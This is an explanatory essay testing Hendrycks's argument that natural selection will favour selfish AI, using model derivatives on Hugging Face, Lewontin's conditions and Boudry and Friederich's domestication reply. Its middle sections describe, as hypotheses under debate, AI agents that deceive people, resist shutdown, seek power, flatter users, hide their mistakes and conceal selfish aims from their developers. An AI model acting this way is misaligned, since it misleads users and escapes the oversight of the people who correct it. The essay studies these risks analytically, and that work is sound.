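# Natural or artificial selection among open AI models: testing the Darwinian argument about selfish AI

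## How open models are copied and modified, and what selection requires

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, so that other people can download it, change it and publish the result. Much of this happens on hubs, which are public sites for uploading, downloading and modifying models. Hugging Face is the largest, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, when they collected the record of every public model on the site. Both figures count uploads, so a single trained system can appear many times in slightly different forms. Hundreds of thousands of the uploads are modified versions of someone else's model.

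Users of the hub rework some models thousands of times and ignore others, and the reworked versions tend to resemble the models they came from, which looks a good deal like evolution. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, answers that AI development so far is closer to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals breed. Both sides have in mind more capable systems than those now shared on hubs. But a hub is one of the few places where anyone can check the evolutionary claims against data, because it holds a very large population of models and a public, though patchy, record of which came from which.

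### One family of models: IBM's Granite 3.1

Granite 3.1 is a language model from IBM. Like other language models, it consists mostly of numbers, called weights. The model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over a very large amount of text, until the predictions are good. The result is stored as a set of files, and anyone who copies them has exactly the same model.

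A base model is a model that was trained from scratch in this way and is used to make other models. A derivative is a model made from one or more existing models. There are four common ways to make a derivative.

The first is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. This can change any of the weights. If W is a table of weights in the parent, the fine-tuned version has W + ΔW, where ΔW is usually small.

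An adapter achieves a similar effect by training far fewer numbers. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the most common design, the add-on replaces ΔW with the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of width 8 needs only 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many. People often publish the add-on by itself, but it is useless without the model it modifies.

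Quantizing compresses a model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Quantizing isn't meant to teach the model anything new. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but the model's behaviour usually stays close to its parent's.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging the corresponding weights. The parent models generally need the same internal layout, so in practice they are often related. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction and the other methods to asexual reproduction, and found that merges were considerably rarer.

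In the 2025 snapshot, the Granite 3.1 family has 147 members: IBM's base model and 146 derivatives, many of them from outside developers. Eighteen derivatives come directly from the base model, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Sixteen of those eighteen have no offspring. The other 128 derivatives, nearly nine in ten of the total, all descend from the remaining two, which are both fine-tunes, and one of these has many more descendants than the other. The tree has five generations and no merges, so every derivative has exactly one parent and can be traced back to IBM's model through a single chain, or lineage. Some lineages elsewhere on the hub approach forty generations.

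The thirteen quantized versions without offspring fit a wider pattern. Laufer and colleagues found that quantized versions and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring. This is probably because people quantize a model to run it, and a developer who wants to train it further will usually go back to the full-precision original. The original is still there and does not age, so somebody could start a new branch of the Granite family tomorrow from its oldest member.

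The family trees are based on tags that uploaders can add to a model's entry on the hub to name its parent. A derivative whose maker left out the tag looks like a founder with no ancestors. The tags also don't cover some relations. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in several sizes, but the versions with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights appear in the snapshot as separate base models with separate families. The figure of 146 for Granite is therefore probably a minimum.

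### Lewontin's three conditions

The most influential short statement of what natural selection requires comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who published it in 1970. Boudry and Friederich set out his three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differential fitness: individuals with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates, depending on the environment.
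- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, so that the offspring of prolific parents tend to be prolific too.

In 1985 Lewontin stated the conditions more abstractly, without the biological term "phenotype" (an organism's observable characteristics), which made them easier to apply to things other than organisms. All three conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient.

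A hypothetical example shows why selection requires variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Suppose a hub holds 100 models, of which 50 give short answers and 50 give long ones. Every short-answer model leaves three derivatives and every long-answer model leaves one. If derivatives answer in the style of their parents, the next generation has 150 short-answer models and 50 long-answer ones, so the share of short-answer models rises from 50 to 75 percent. If a coin toss decides each derivative's style instead, there is no heredity. Short-answer models still have three times as many offspring, but their share of the next generation is about 50 percent. With heredity but equal numbers of derivatives, the share also stays at 50 percent. And if all 100 models had given short answers from the start, there would have been no variation to select from. In a similar real case that Boudry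 and Friederich mention, most computer viruses multiply at different rates, but no mutation or recombination supplies new variants.

A hub seems to meet all three conditions.

Its models vary in size, language, licence and behaviour, including whether they refuse dangerous requests. The October list included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and an "uncensored" derivative of it. The label is used for versions whose makers have tried to remove the refusals.

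Open models differ enormously in fitness if it is measured by their number of derivatives. Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report as listing 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Granite 3.1 had 146 in the earlier snapshot.

As for heredity, a derivative starts with its parent's weights, and Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble one another more than randomly chosen models do.

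This evidence is still tentative. Qwen is a series of base models backed by a large company, so comparing it with a single Granite release is lopsided, and its lead might come from Alibaba's reputation as much as from anything in the weights. The lead is still growing. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives. The family resemblance is between the descriptions that accompany models on the hub, which record licences and languages but not how a model behaves when somebody tries to switch it off.

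### Why breeding satisfies the conditions too

Lewontin's conditions require that some variants leave more offspring than others, for whatever reason. This requirement is met whether a cold winter kills the thin-coated animals in a population or a farmer keeps them from breeding. The variation can also come from any source. If a developer picks training examples to make a model better at Portuguese, the resulting model counts as a variant just as much as one produced by a random copying error.

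Selection in this minimal sense is any process with variation, heredity and differences in fitness, whatever causes those differences. It includes blind selection, in which no one chooses which variants reproduce, and breeding, in which people do. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, then discussed the half-deliberate selection that farmers practise when they simply keep their best animals, and then turned to selection without any chooser.

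Boudry and Friederich use dogs to show how much the difference matters. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs reproduce and prevent others, so all three conditions hold. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Other breeds are aggressive because their breeders wanted fighting dogs. Knowing that selection took place is almost no help in predicting a breed's temperament unless one also knows what the breeders wanted. Boudry and Friederich consider it a verbal matter whether breeding is called "natural selection". It would be a mistake, however, to establish selection in the minimal sense, which is easy, and then predict the traits that blind selection tends to produce.

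A population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it was once domesticated but now reproduces outside their control. Neither term describes temperament, so AI systems that people breed aren't necessarily safe. As Boudry and Friederich point out, systems that an army selects for lethality are fully domesticated in this sense.

The way models develop on a hub usually resembles breeding. Someone downloads a model, alters it for a purpose and uploads the result, and other people decide whether to build on it. The human role in this process has started to become slightly less clear. 凤凰网科技 reports that in September 2026 software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the hub's new repositories, which include datasets and small applications as well as models. Some of these agents may have been following a person's exact instructions, and the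 count does not separate those cases from the rest.

### The question and the steps towards an answer

Showing that open models evolve in the minimal sense does little to settle whether selection on a hub supports predictions of selfish AI, or whether hobbyists and companies are only breeding models and getting more or less what they want. "Selfish" has two meanings here. Evolutionary selfishness means having traits that increase one's own copying, whatever one's motives. A spaniel's floppy ears qualify, because people like them and breed more spaniels. Behavioural selfishness means pursuing one's own survival, resources or power at others' expense. People worry about this second kind in AI, and a model could be very successful on a hub without it.

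A reader can judge the matter in eight steps, roughly in this order.

1. Work out what the Darwinian argument predicts, and under which conditions. Otherwise any popular model will look like a confirmation.
2. Choose what is supposed to be evolving. It could be the files, the lineages, the training recipes or single traits, and one of these can flourish while another dies out.
3. Measure heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that passes from parent models to their derivatives. A trait that every fine-tuner overwrites cannot build up over generations, however useful it is.
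4. Measure fitness, and say each time whether the count is of copies or of derivatives. The two can point in opposite directions: on the October list a quantized version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 had 1.38 million downloads and the original 117,000, although quantized versions seldom have offspring.
5. Separate selection from everything else that changes a population. A trait can spread by luck, or because a famous laboratory's model happened to have it, or because nearly everyone who makes a derivative makes the same alteration.
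6. Find out who selects. One breeder with a plan is a different thing from a hundred thousand strangers, none of whom intends the overall result.
7. Decide how much it matters that models on a hub do not copy themselves.
8. Settle which observations would count for selection of selfish traits and which would count against it, preferably before looking at the data.

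## The argument that selection will make AI selfish, and what it predicts

The fullest statement of the Darwinian argument is by Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It is about AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and mainly about future ones that match or surpass people. The argument has two parts. One is that evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, and the other is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. With the intermediate steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

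1. Companies and countries compete, and those that hand more work and more decisions to AI agents will beat those that hold back.
2. There will be many AI agents, with different goals, abilities and restraints.
3. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers (or the agents themselves) will adapt, copy or imitate what already works.
4. Some agents will spread more than others because of their traits.
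5. Premises 2 to 4 are Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI agents.
6. Under strong competition, this selection will outweigh people's efforts to make agents safe.
7. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, which in AI agents include deceiving people, avoiding shutdown and seeking power.
8. The special circumstances in which altruism evolves in nature will mostly not hold between AI agents and people.
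9. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

### How the steps are meant to work

To support the steps about competition, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents goals and restrictions, such as not breaking the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent only not to get caught. That agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and a few things it can't, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. In this scenario, managers check the agents' work carefully at first, stop checking after months without a mistake, and eventually give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

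His historical evidence is the move from programs like Deep Blue, the chess computer of 1997, to deep learning. Engineers could read Deep Blue's rules, but nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its answers. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because the networks performed better. This is a fair example of competition weakening a safety property, though being opaque doesn't make a system selfish.

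For premise 7, Hendrycks lists traits that could help an agent spread, including being useful and merely appearing useful. People who train AI systems reward the answers they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken, they reward the system for telling them what they want to hear. An agent will also last longer if a business can't easily switch it off. An agent that gains influence and resources can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. None of this requires bad intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no intentions, yet it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

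Animals sometimes help others in ways that reduce their own reproduction. Under premise 8, Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that usually explain this would not make AI agents keep helping people. Reciprocity lasts only as long as people have something to offer in return. Kin selection can favor helping a relative if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is how much the help increases the relative's reproduction, and c is how much it reduces the helper's. For full siblings r is one half, so b must be more than twice c. Between AI agents and people r is close to zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks prints the inequality the wrong way round, but he clearly means this.) He thinks selection between groups wouldn't help people either, because groups made up only of AI agents would do better than mixed ones once people no longer added anything.

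Hendrycks hedges most of the paper with "may" and "could", but his slides, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), open with the firmer claim that advanced AI systems will be selfish because natural selection will dominate. In the paper, he does treat selection itself as assured, given Lewontin's conditions, and concludes that only its intensity is in question. He expects selection to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, come in many varieties and face fierce economic or international competition.

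But the direction of selection is in question too. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it reduces to

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait and w is fitness, here the number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose half of a population of agents resist shutdown (z = 1) and half accept it (z = 0). If each resister leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, the covariance is 0.5 and average fitness is 2, so the share of resisters rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent. If owners prefer agents that stop when told to, and the numbers of copies are the other way round, the share falls to 25 percent. Selection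 is equally intense in both cases.

### Why Hendrycks sets breeding aside

One objection is that people decide which AI systems to copy and can reject selfish ones. Hendrycks replies in an appendix that people who seem to be choosing often have little choice. A company that picks the safest agent over the most competitive one may lose its market, so its decision reflects the competition more than its values. Hendrycks sees no point in denying that selecting an AI system for competitiveness is natural selection, and on that view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

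He also doubts that breeding would work. Developers can't select against all deception, and even if some build unselfish agents, others may build selfish agents that outcompete the unselfish ones. By the time people discover a problem with an agent, society may depend on it too heavily to withdraw it.

The appendix also appeals to authority, accurately quoting the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith that the distinction between natural and artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". The remark gives the argument little support, because Godfrey-Smith wasn't discussing which traits selection tends to produce. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), he was asking what a process must have to count as evolution by natural selection. It doesn't matter for that question whether a person does the choosing. He notes that preference and choice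 are important causes in many cases that people call natural, presumably including a peahen's choice of mate.

### The charge of equivocation

Boudry and Friederich object that "natural selection" changes meaning partway through the argument. Premises 2 to 5 need only selection in the minimal sense, which includes breeding. Premise 7, the tendency towards selfishness, rests on cases like lions that kill the cubs of rival males and cuckoos that leave their eggs in other birds' nests. Nobody was choosing which lions or cuckoos should reproduce, so these are cases of blind selection. Together, the premises support a conclusion about AI only if the selection of AI systems is also blind, or at least has similar results. They cite meek dog breeds as a case where selection had the opposite result.

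This is a good objection to the short form of the argument, in which meeting Lewontin's conditions is enough to make selfishness likely. It is weaker against the appendix, where Hendrycks argues that competition will affect people's choices in a way that makes breeding turn out like blind selection. That is a factual claim, which may or may not be true.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection will make AI selfish, partly because of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses than aircraft and its workings are harder to understand, but they don't see why either difference should favour selfishness. The comparison shows that competition can reward safety, but plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer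 may never find out that an AI system has misled them.

An agent that understood what its breeders were selecting for might also deliberately hide its selfish aims from them to get itself copied. Boudry and Friederich point out that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without developers ever selecting effectively against it. This objection seems right for deliberate scheming, but it doesn't cover the more ordinary case of systems that tell people what they want to hear, because people's approval can spread that trait even if no system had any aims to begin with.

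In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model isn't deceptive in the biological sense, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That premise may be false on a hub. If people build on the models that impress them, a model whose answers are more convincing than correct could have more derivatives.

Boudry and Friederich do accept the conclusion for AI systems that copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, provided that the copies vary and compete for resources such as computing time and money. They expect that after many generations such systems would strive for dominance and resist shutdown. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of the factory that makes them, and the winners reproduce. They add that escaping human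 control wouldn't necessarily make evolution blind, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own development. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* about how close the world is to needing such a ban.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

The argument also shifts between the evolutionary and the behavioural sense of "selfish". Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. This is close to the evolutionary sense, and his examples include systems so charming or funny that their users would be upset to lose them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his paper but describes selfish traits as those that expand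 AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, which is much closer to the behavioural sense.

The claim that selection favours selfish AI is almost true by definition in the evolutionary sense of "selfish", because it only means that the systems that spread have traits that help them spread. The alarming conclusion is about how AI will behave, and it needs a further argument. Hendrycks himself notes in the appendix that selfishness in his sense doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself. An agent might spread its information more effectively by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for similar agents.

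A reader who signed as EJT developed the distinction in a reply to *AI and Evolution* (2023), a summary that Hendrycks posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H. A parent who looks after a child out of love acts from concern for someone else but loses no fitness by it. Something similar could be true of AI systems. People are probably more likely to keep and copy the ones that seem to care about human welfare, and in that case caring behaviour is evolutionarily selfish.

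A system that only pretended to care could also spread this way. EJT responds that such a system would need patience, an understanding of its own situation and skill at deception, and that people might weed out selfish systems before they developed these. But people can copy only what they can observe, and a good imitation of concern looks the same as real concern. The reply therefore shows that the fittest systems need not be uncaring, but not that selection will produce caring ones.

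EJT also questions premise 8, suggesting that altruistic AI systems could read one another's source code, recognise other altruists and keep egoists out of their groups. This is optimistic for systems like today's language models, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights.

### What a formal model would have to settle

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics both have many. Cowen wanted a model that included two things he thought the paper had neglected. One was that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. The other was that people can set terms for AI systems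 much as employers do for employees, and stop investing in those that shirk. Other researchers have since published formal models.

The verbal arguments leave open how often users must catch bad behaviour to stop it from spreading, which a toy calculation can illustrate. Suppose that a model that hides its mistakes gets 10 percent more derivatives than one that doesn't, unless its users catch it, in which case it gets none. If p is the chance that they catch it, the trait spreads when 1.1 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, so it spreads if p is below about 9 percent and declines if p is higher. In effect, Hendrycks expects people to miss a lot of bad behaviour, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to catch enough of it, but neither side gives a number.

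### Three claims to test on a hub

Applied to the models on a hub, the argument breaks down into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Selection in the minimal sense occurs: some trait that derivatives inherit affects how many copies or derivatives a model leaves.
2. Selection favours some traits that adopters do not want. An adopter is anyone who downloads a model to use it or build on it.
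3. Some of those unwanted traits are behaviourally selfish.

People who talk about AI evolving may mean any of these claims. The blogger bturtel argues that natural selection is already shaping AI models, which requires only claim 1. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of a textbook by Hendrycks, makes the much stronger prediction that AI systems will by default become "selfish", meaning optimised for their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing.

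For claim 2, a trait is unwanted if adopters would remove it given a free and easy way to do so. "Uncensored" models therefore don't support the claim, whatever harm they do to third parties, because their adopters chose them for their lack of refusals. The trait must also contribute to the model's success. Selection hasn't favoured a flaw that is common only because thousands of derivatives inherited it from a popular base model.

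A hub is a milder environment than the one Hendrycks worries about. It has plenty of variety, but a hobbyist who picks a less competitive model doesn't go bankrupt, and most of the models do nothing until somebody runs them. Hendrycks also says that not everything that evolves is dangerous. His examples include car designs, which aren't agents, and political parties, which can't exist without people. Many models on a hub aren't agents either. Evidence for the stronger claims would therefore be more informative than evidence against them, because if selfish traits spread even among hobbyists, there would be more reason to expect them among competing firms.

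Claim 1 could fail if, for example, fine-tuning erased most of the traits that distinguish parent models from one another. A hub would then be a large population of AI models with lots of copying and very unequal success, but without selection on those traits. That would weaken Hendrycks's claim that AI systems straightforwardly meet Lewontin's conditions, but it wouldn't refute him. He counts imitation and the reuse of designs and training data as forms of inheritance, so selection might be acting through those. Future agents might also pass on their traits more faithfully than today's derivatives do.

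If claim 1 held and claim 2 failed, models on the hub would be evolving towards what people want, as Boudry and Friederich expect. The hub would then be an example from AI, and not just from dogs, of a population that meets Lewontin's conditions without becoming selfish. But it would be little evidence against premise 6, that competition will overwhelm people's efforts at safety, because few adopters on a hub face that kind of competition. A better test of premise 6 would be whether unwanted traits spread more among companies in highly competitive markets than among hobbyists.

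Claim 3 could fail even if claim 2 held. The unwanted traits might be flattery, padded answers, or good scores on public tests combined with poor performance on real work. Such a result would weaken the comparison with breeding, since adopters would be getting traits they hadn't asked for, but it wouldn't be evidence of selection for power or survival. Finding no selfish behaviour would also mean little if the models were incapable of it, as an image classifier is incapable of resisting shutdown. That finding would bear on Hendrycks's prediction only if the models could act on their own and the researchers had given them tasks in which deceiving the user or avoiding shutdown would help them succeed.

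## Choosing what evolves: files, lineages, recipes or traits

Any claim about selection on a hub depends on what counts as an individual and what counts as its offspring. Each download copies a model's files, so it could count as a birth. One could instead count only derivatives, or track a training dataset rather than files as developers apply it to one model after another.

### Replicators and the things that carry them

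The biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull described evolution in terms of two roles. A replicator, such as a gene, leaves reliable copies of itself. A vehicle, which Hull called an interactor, interacts with its environment in ways that affect how many copies the replicators leave. An animal is an example.

On a hub, the weights are the obvious replicator. The interactor is the running instance, which starts when somebody loads the weights into a computer and ends when they close it. Users judge a model by what its instances do, but they copy the files. If an instance flatters a user who then recommends the model, the weights get copied more, but the instance doesn't benefit. An instance that resisted being closed might run for another week without adding any copies of its weights. Selection on the files therefore wouldn't automatically favour instances that try to preserve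 themselves. Similarly, the biologist David Queller writes in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of book reviews with replies, that selfish genes do not necessarily build selfish organisms.

The book under review, Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), does without the two roles and needs only what he calls Darwinian individuals, which vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. He thinks it is a mistake to treat anything that doesn't reproduce as a unit of selection. Kim Sterelny, one of the reviewers, offers a counterexample. Some acacia trees house ants, which guard the tree in return. The tree and its ants look like a single well-adapted unit, but the combination has no offspring, because trees produce trees and ants produce ants. Godfrey-Smith replies that the trees and ants evolved as two populations,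 each part of the other's environment, and that this is enough to explain the combination.

AI agents are often combinations too. One may consist of a base model, an adapter, written instructions and software tools, all made by different people and each with its own history of copying. Godfrey-Smith's approach suits a hub better, because the hub records the parents of files but not of instances. But Dawkins and Hull's distinction is still useful, because the thing that behaves selfishly may not be the thing that people copy.

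### Births in one worked case

The question of whether a download counts as a birth resembles an old problem about plants. A strawberry plant sends out runners that grow into new plants, and every Red Delicious apple tree derives from one tree in Iowa. Some biologists regard all the plants that arise this way as parts of one scattered individual, which has grown but not reproduced. Godfrey-Smith objects that if a new individual had to be genetically new, bacteria that divide without mutating would not be reproducing, although bacteria plainly evolve. He counts exact duplicates as separate individuals as long as one can tell which came from which and roughly where each begins and ends, and a downloaded copy can meet these conditions.

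Counting downloads can explain why one model is more common than another, but not how a new kind of model arose, because the copies are identical until somebody alters one.

Take a base model with 1,000 downloads and the same children as Granite 3.1: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Two of the fine-tunes have derivatives of their own. The number of offspring depends on the unit:

| Unit | Parent | Birth | Offspring of the base model |
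|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded model | The model it came from | Someone uploads a derivative | 18, or 5 if quantized versions count as mere copies |
| Downloaded copy | The file on the hub | Someone downloads the file | 1,000 |
| Running instance | None, since it starts from a file | Someone loads the weights | None |
| Lineage | The lineage it branches off from | A model gains another derivative | 18 branches, 2 of which continue |
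| Recipe | The same recipe, or an earlier version of it | Someone trains or alters a model with it | None, unless someone trains another model the same way |
| Trait | A model that has the trait | A derivative keeps the trait | Anything from 0 to 18 |

A rival base model with 5,000 downloads and three fine-tunes, none with derivatives of its own, would have much higher fitness than the first model if downloads counted as offspring, but lower fitness if derivatives did. Developers who want a good starting point for further training would have preferred the first model, while people who want to run a model as it is would have preferred the rival.

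Lineages are awkward units because their reproduction is hard to distinguish from their growth. Godfrey-Smith asks whether a buffalo herd that grows and then splits has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. The same question applies to Qwen, whose more than 170,000 derivatives show that the family is large, but not that it has produced many daughter families.

A recipe can be a dataset, a training method or the formula for a merge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another of the reviewers, defends abstract units of this kind. On his view a gene is information, like a poem or a recipe, and the molecule merely carries it. He imagines a computer that reads a couple's genomes, mixes them as sexual reproduction would, and specifies DNA for a laboratory to build. The baby would be theirs, although no DNA passed from them to the child. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the baby would be theirs but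 still holds that only particular material objects reproduce.

On a hub, a recipe can spread among models that share no weights. The thirteen quantized versions in the example will probably have no descendants to continue the base model's lineage, but each counts as a success for the quantization method used to make it. A recipe's spread is hard to track. Laufer and colleagues found that the dataset most often listed on Hugging Face was "imagefolder", which is the name of a tool for loading any folder of pictures and so doesn't identify the data.

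Single traits are harder to treat as individuals. Queller proposes taking the smallest variable piece of DNA, usually one letter, as the unit. In his reply to Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith points out that such a population could contain only four kinds of individual, so nothing new would arise in it. Treating each weight in a model as an individual would cause a similar problem, since a trait like refusing dangerous requests depends on many weights together. It is simpler to treat a trait as a property of models and track how the share of models that have it changes.

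The uploaded model is the best unit to start with when looking for selection of selfish traits, with its derivatives treated as offspring. Unlike downloads, derivatives can differ from their parents, and the hub keeps at least some record of their parentage. Datasets should be counted separately because they can carry a trait from one model family to another.

### How Darwinian a hub is

Lewontin's conditions give a yes or a no, but populations can meet them to different degrees. Godfrey-Smith therefore places populations in what he calls a Darwinian space, in which each dimension is a property that a population can have more or less of. Populations that score highly throughout are clear, or "paradigm", cases of Darwinian evolution, and the others are more marginal. Dennett's review lists five dimensions:

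- Fidelity of heredity (H): how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation (V).
- Competition over reproduction (α): how far one individual's offspring come at the expense of another's.
- Continuity (C): whether small changes in an individual make only small differences to its fitness. Biologists also call this the smoothness of the fitness landscape.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S): how far differences in reproduction come from the individuals themselves. If lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other has a large family, S is low.

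If H is very low, useful traits disappear faster than they accumulate. If C is very low, a population can get stuck with a poor design because every small change makes it worse.

A download normally copies a model without errors, whereas a human cell division introduces about 1.8 single-letter errors into six billion letters of DNA, by Godfrey-Smith's estimate. How closely a derivative matches its parent depends on the trait. A fine-tune nearly always keeps its parent's internal layout, but about 15 percent of derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' data had a different licence from their parent.

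Open models vary a lot, but the variation hardly ever comes from copying errors. Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks for leaving open whether variation in AI systems would arise by accident or by design. On a model hub, developers introduce most of it deliberately, although they often can't predict what their changes will do. It is easy to overestimate the amount of variation, because many uploads are near-duplicates, such as thirteen quantized versions of one model.

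Competition among models is weaker than in most animal populations. A new upload doesn't remove another model from the site, although it may draw away some of that model's users.

The evidence is mixed on whether fitness is smooth, meaning that small changes to a model have small effects on how many derivatives it has. Slight changes to a model's weights usually have slight effects on its behaviour, which suggests smoothness. But quantized versions behave much like their parents and seldom have derivatives. A change of licence could also decide whether a company may use a model, even though the weights stay the same. One could test smoothness by checking whether siblings that behave almost identically have similar numbers of derivatives.

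Developers can also skip the hill-climbing. Boudry and Friederich note that technology often advances through large leaps and new designs, and every new base model on a hub is such a leap. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* extends the hill-climbing picture to human culture by adding collaboration and modular designs, both of which are common on a hub.

A hub therefore fits the Darwinian case fairly clearly on fidelity and variation, but more doubtfully on competition and smoothness. Its position on S is uncertain because a famous maker can attract users whatever the model is like.

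### Merges, shared datasets and distillation

Boudry and Friederich add a sixth dimension, which is whether traits are inherited vertically (from parents), horizontally (from others of the same generation) or obliquely (from older individuals that aren't parents). They argue that natural selection "loses traction" when AI developers share improvements freely, because the lines of descent become tangled.

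Merging is the most visible complication in the family tree of models. A fine-tune has a single chain of ancestors, but a merge of two models has two chains, and a merge of two merges can have four. Laufer and colleagues suggest that, if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face may end up in one connected family. Lineages would then be nearly useless as units, but merging wouldn't make the models poor candidates for natural selection, because it resembles sexual reproduction, and sexually reproducing animals are among the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution.

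Shared datasets and distillation are closer to horizontal inheritance. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can pick up some of the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of its weights. Retroviruses such as HIV also reproduce without passing any material to their offspring, yet they evolve very well. But distillation often changes a model that already exists, which is more like the way a prion, a misfolded protein, causes other proteins to misfold in the same way. Godfrey-Smith thinks prions are a very dubious case of reproduction, because the "parent" passes on only one feature.

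Bacteria are a good test of Boudry and Friederich's claim because, as both acknowledge, bacteria pass genes to one another so often that their family tree is badly tangled. Some of these genes protect against antibiotics and travel on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between species. When an antibiotic kills the bacteria that lack these genes, resistance spreads. This is one of the best-known examples of natural selection, so a tangled family tree alone can't stop natural selection.

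Sharing does weaken selection when models copy traits from others at random. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a certain trait, and that they each leave twice as many derivatives as the others. If derivatives get the trait only from their parents, its share rises to about 18 percent in one generation. If half of the derivatives instead match a randomly chosen model on this trait, the share rises to only about 14 percent. The increase is half as large because half of the derivatives no longer inherit the trait from their parents.

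But developers choose what to borrow. If they like the trait, they may use a popular dataset to add it to 10 percent of the derivatives whose parents lacked it. The trait's share then rises to about 26 percent, faster than with vertical inheritance alone. Even if models with the trait had no more derivatives than the others, this borrowing would raise its share to 19 percent. Someone who saw only the rising share could easily mistake the spread of the dataset for a sign that models with the trait were having more derivatives.

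Boudry and Friederich's claim therefore holds for whole lineages, which stop being separate competitors, but not for traits that can move between lineages. They could reply that developers, unlike bacteria, choose what to borrow, but that argument is about who does the selecting and would apply equally if lineages never mixed.

Horizontal inheritance can also spread traits that nobody wants. A plasmid can spread even if it slightly burdens the bacteria that carry it. Similarly, developers of many different model families might adopt a dataset because it makes their models better at mathematics, and it might also make those models more inclined to flatter.

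### Missing and false parents

All these counts rely on the hub's optional parent labels. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that such sites don't check whether the named parent is correct. Mistakes can arise without dishonesty when uploaders forget the label, fill it in wrongly, or repost a model that someone else made.

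A single missing label can badly distort the record of a model family. More than half of Granite's 128 later derivatives descend from one fine-tune. If its maker had left out the label, the family would have appeared to have 80 or fewer derivatives instead of 146, and the fine-tune would have looked like a very successful new base model on the hub.

False labels distort the tree in other ways. If the maker of a grandchild lists the original base model as its parent, the base model is credited with an extra child, and the real parent appears less fit than it was. The apparent resemblance between parents and offspring also changes, because the wrong models are being compared.

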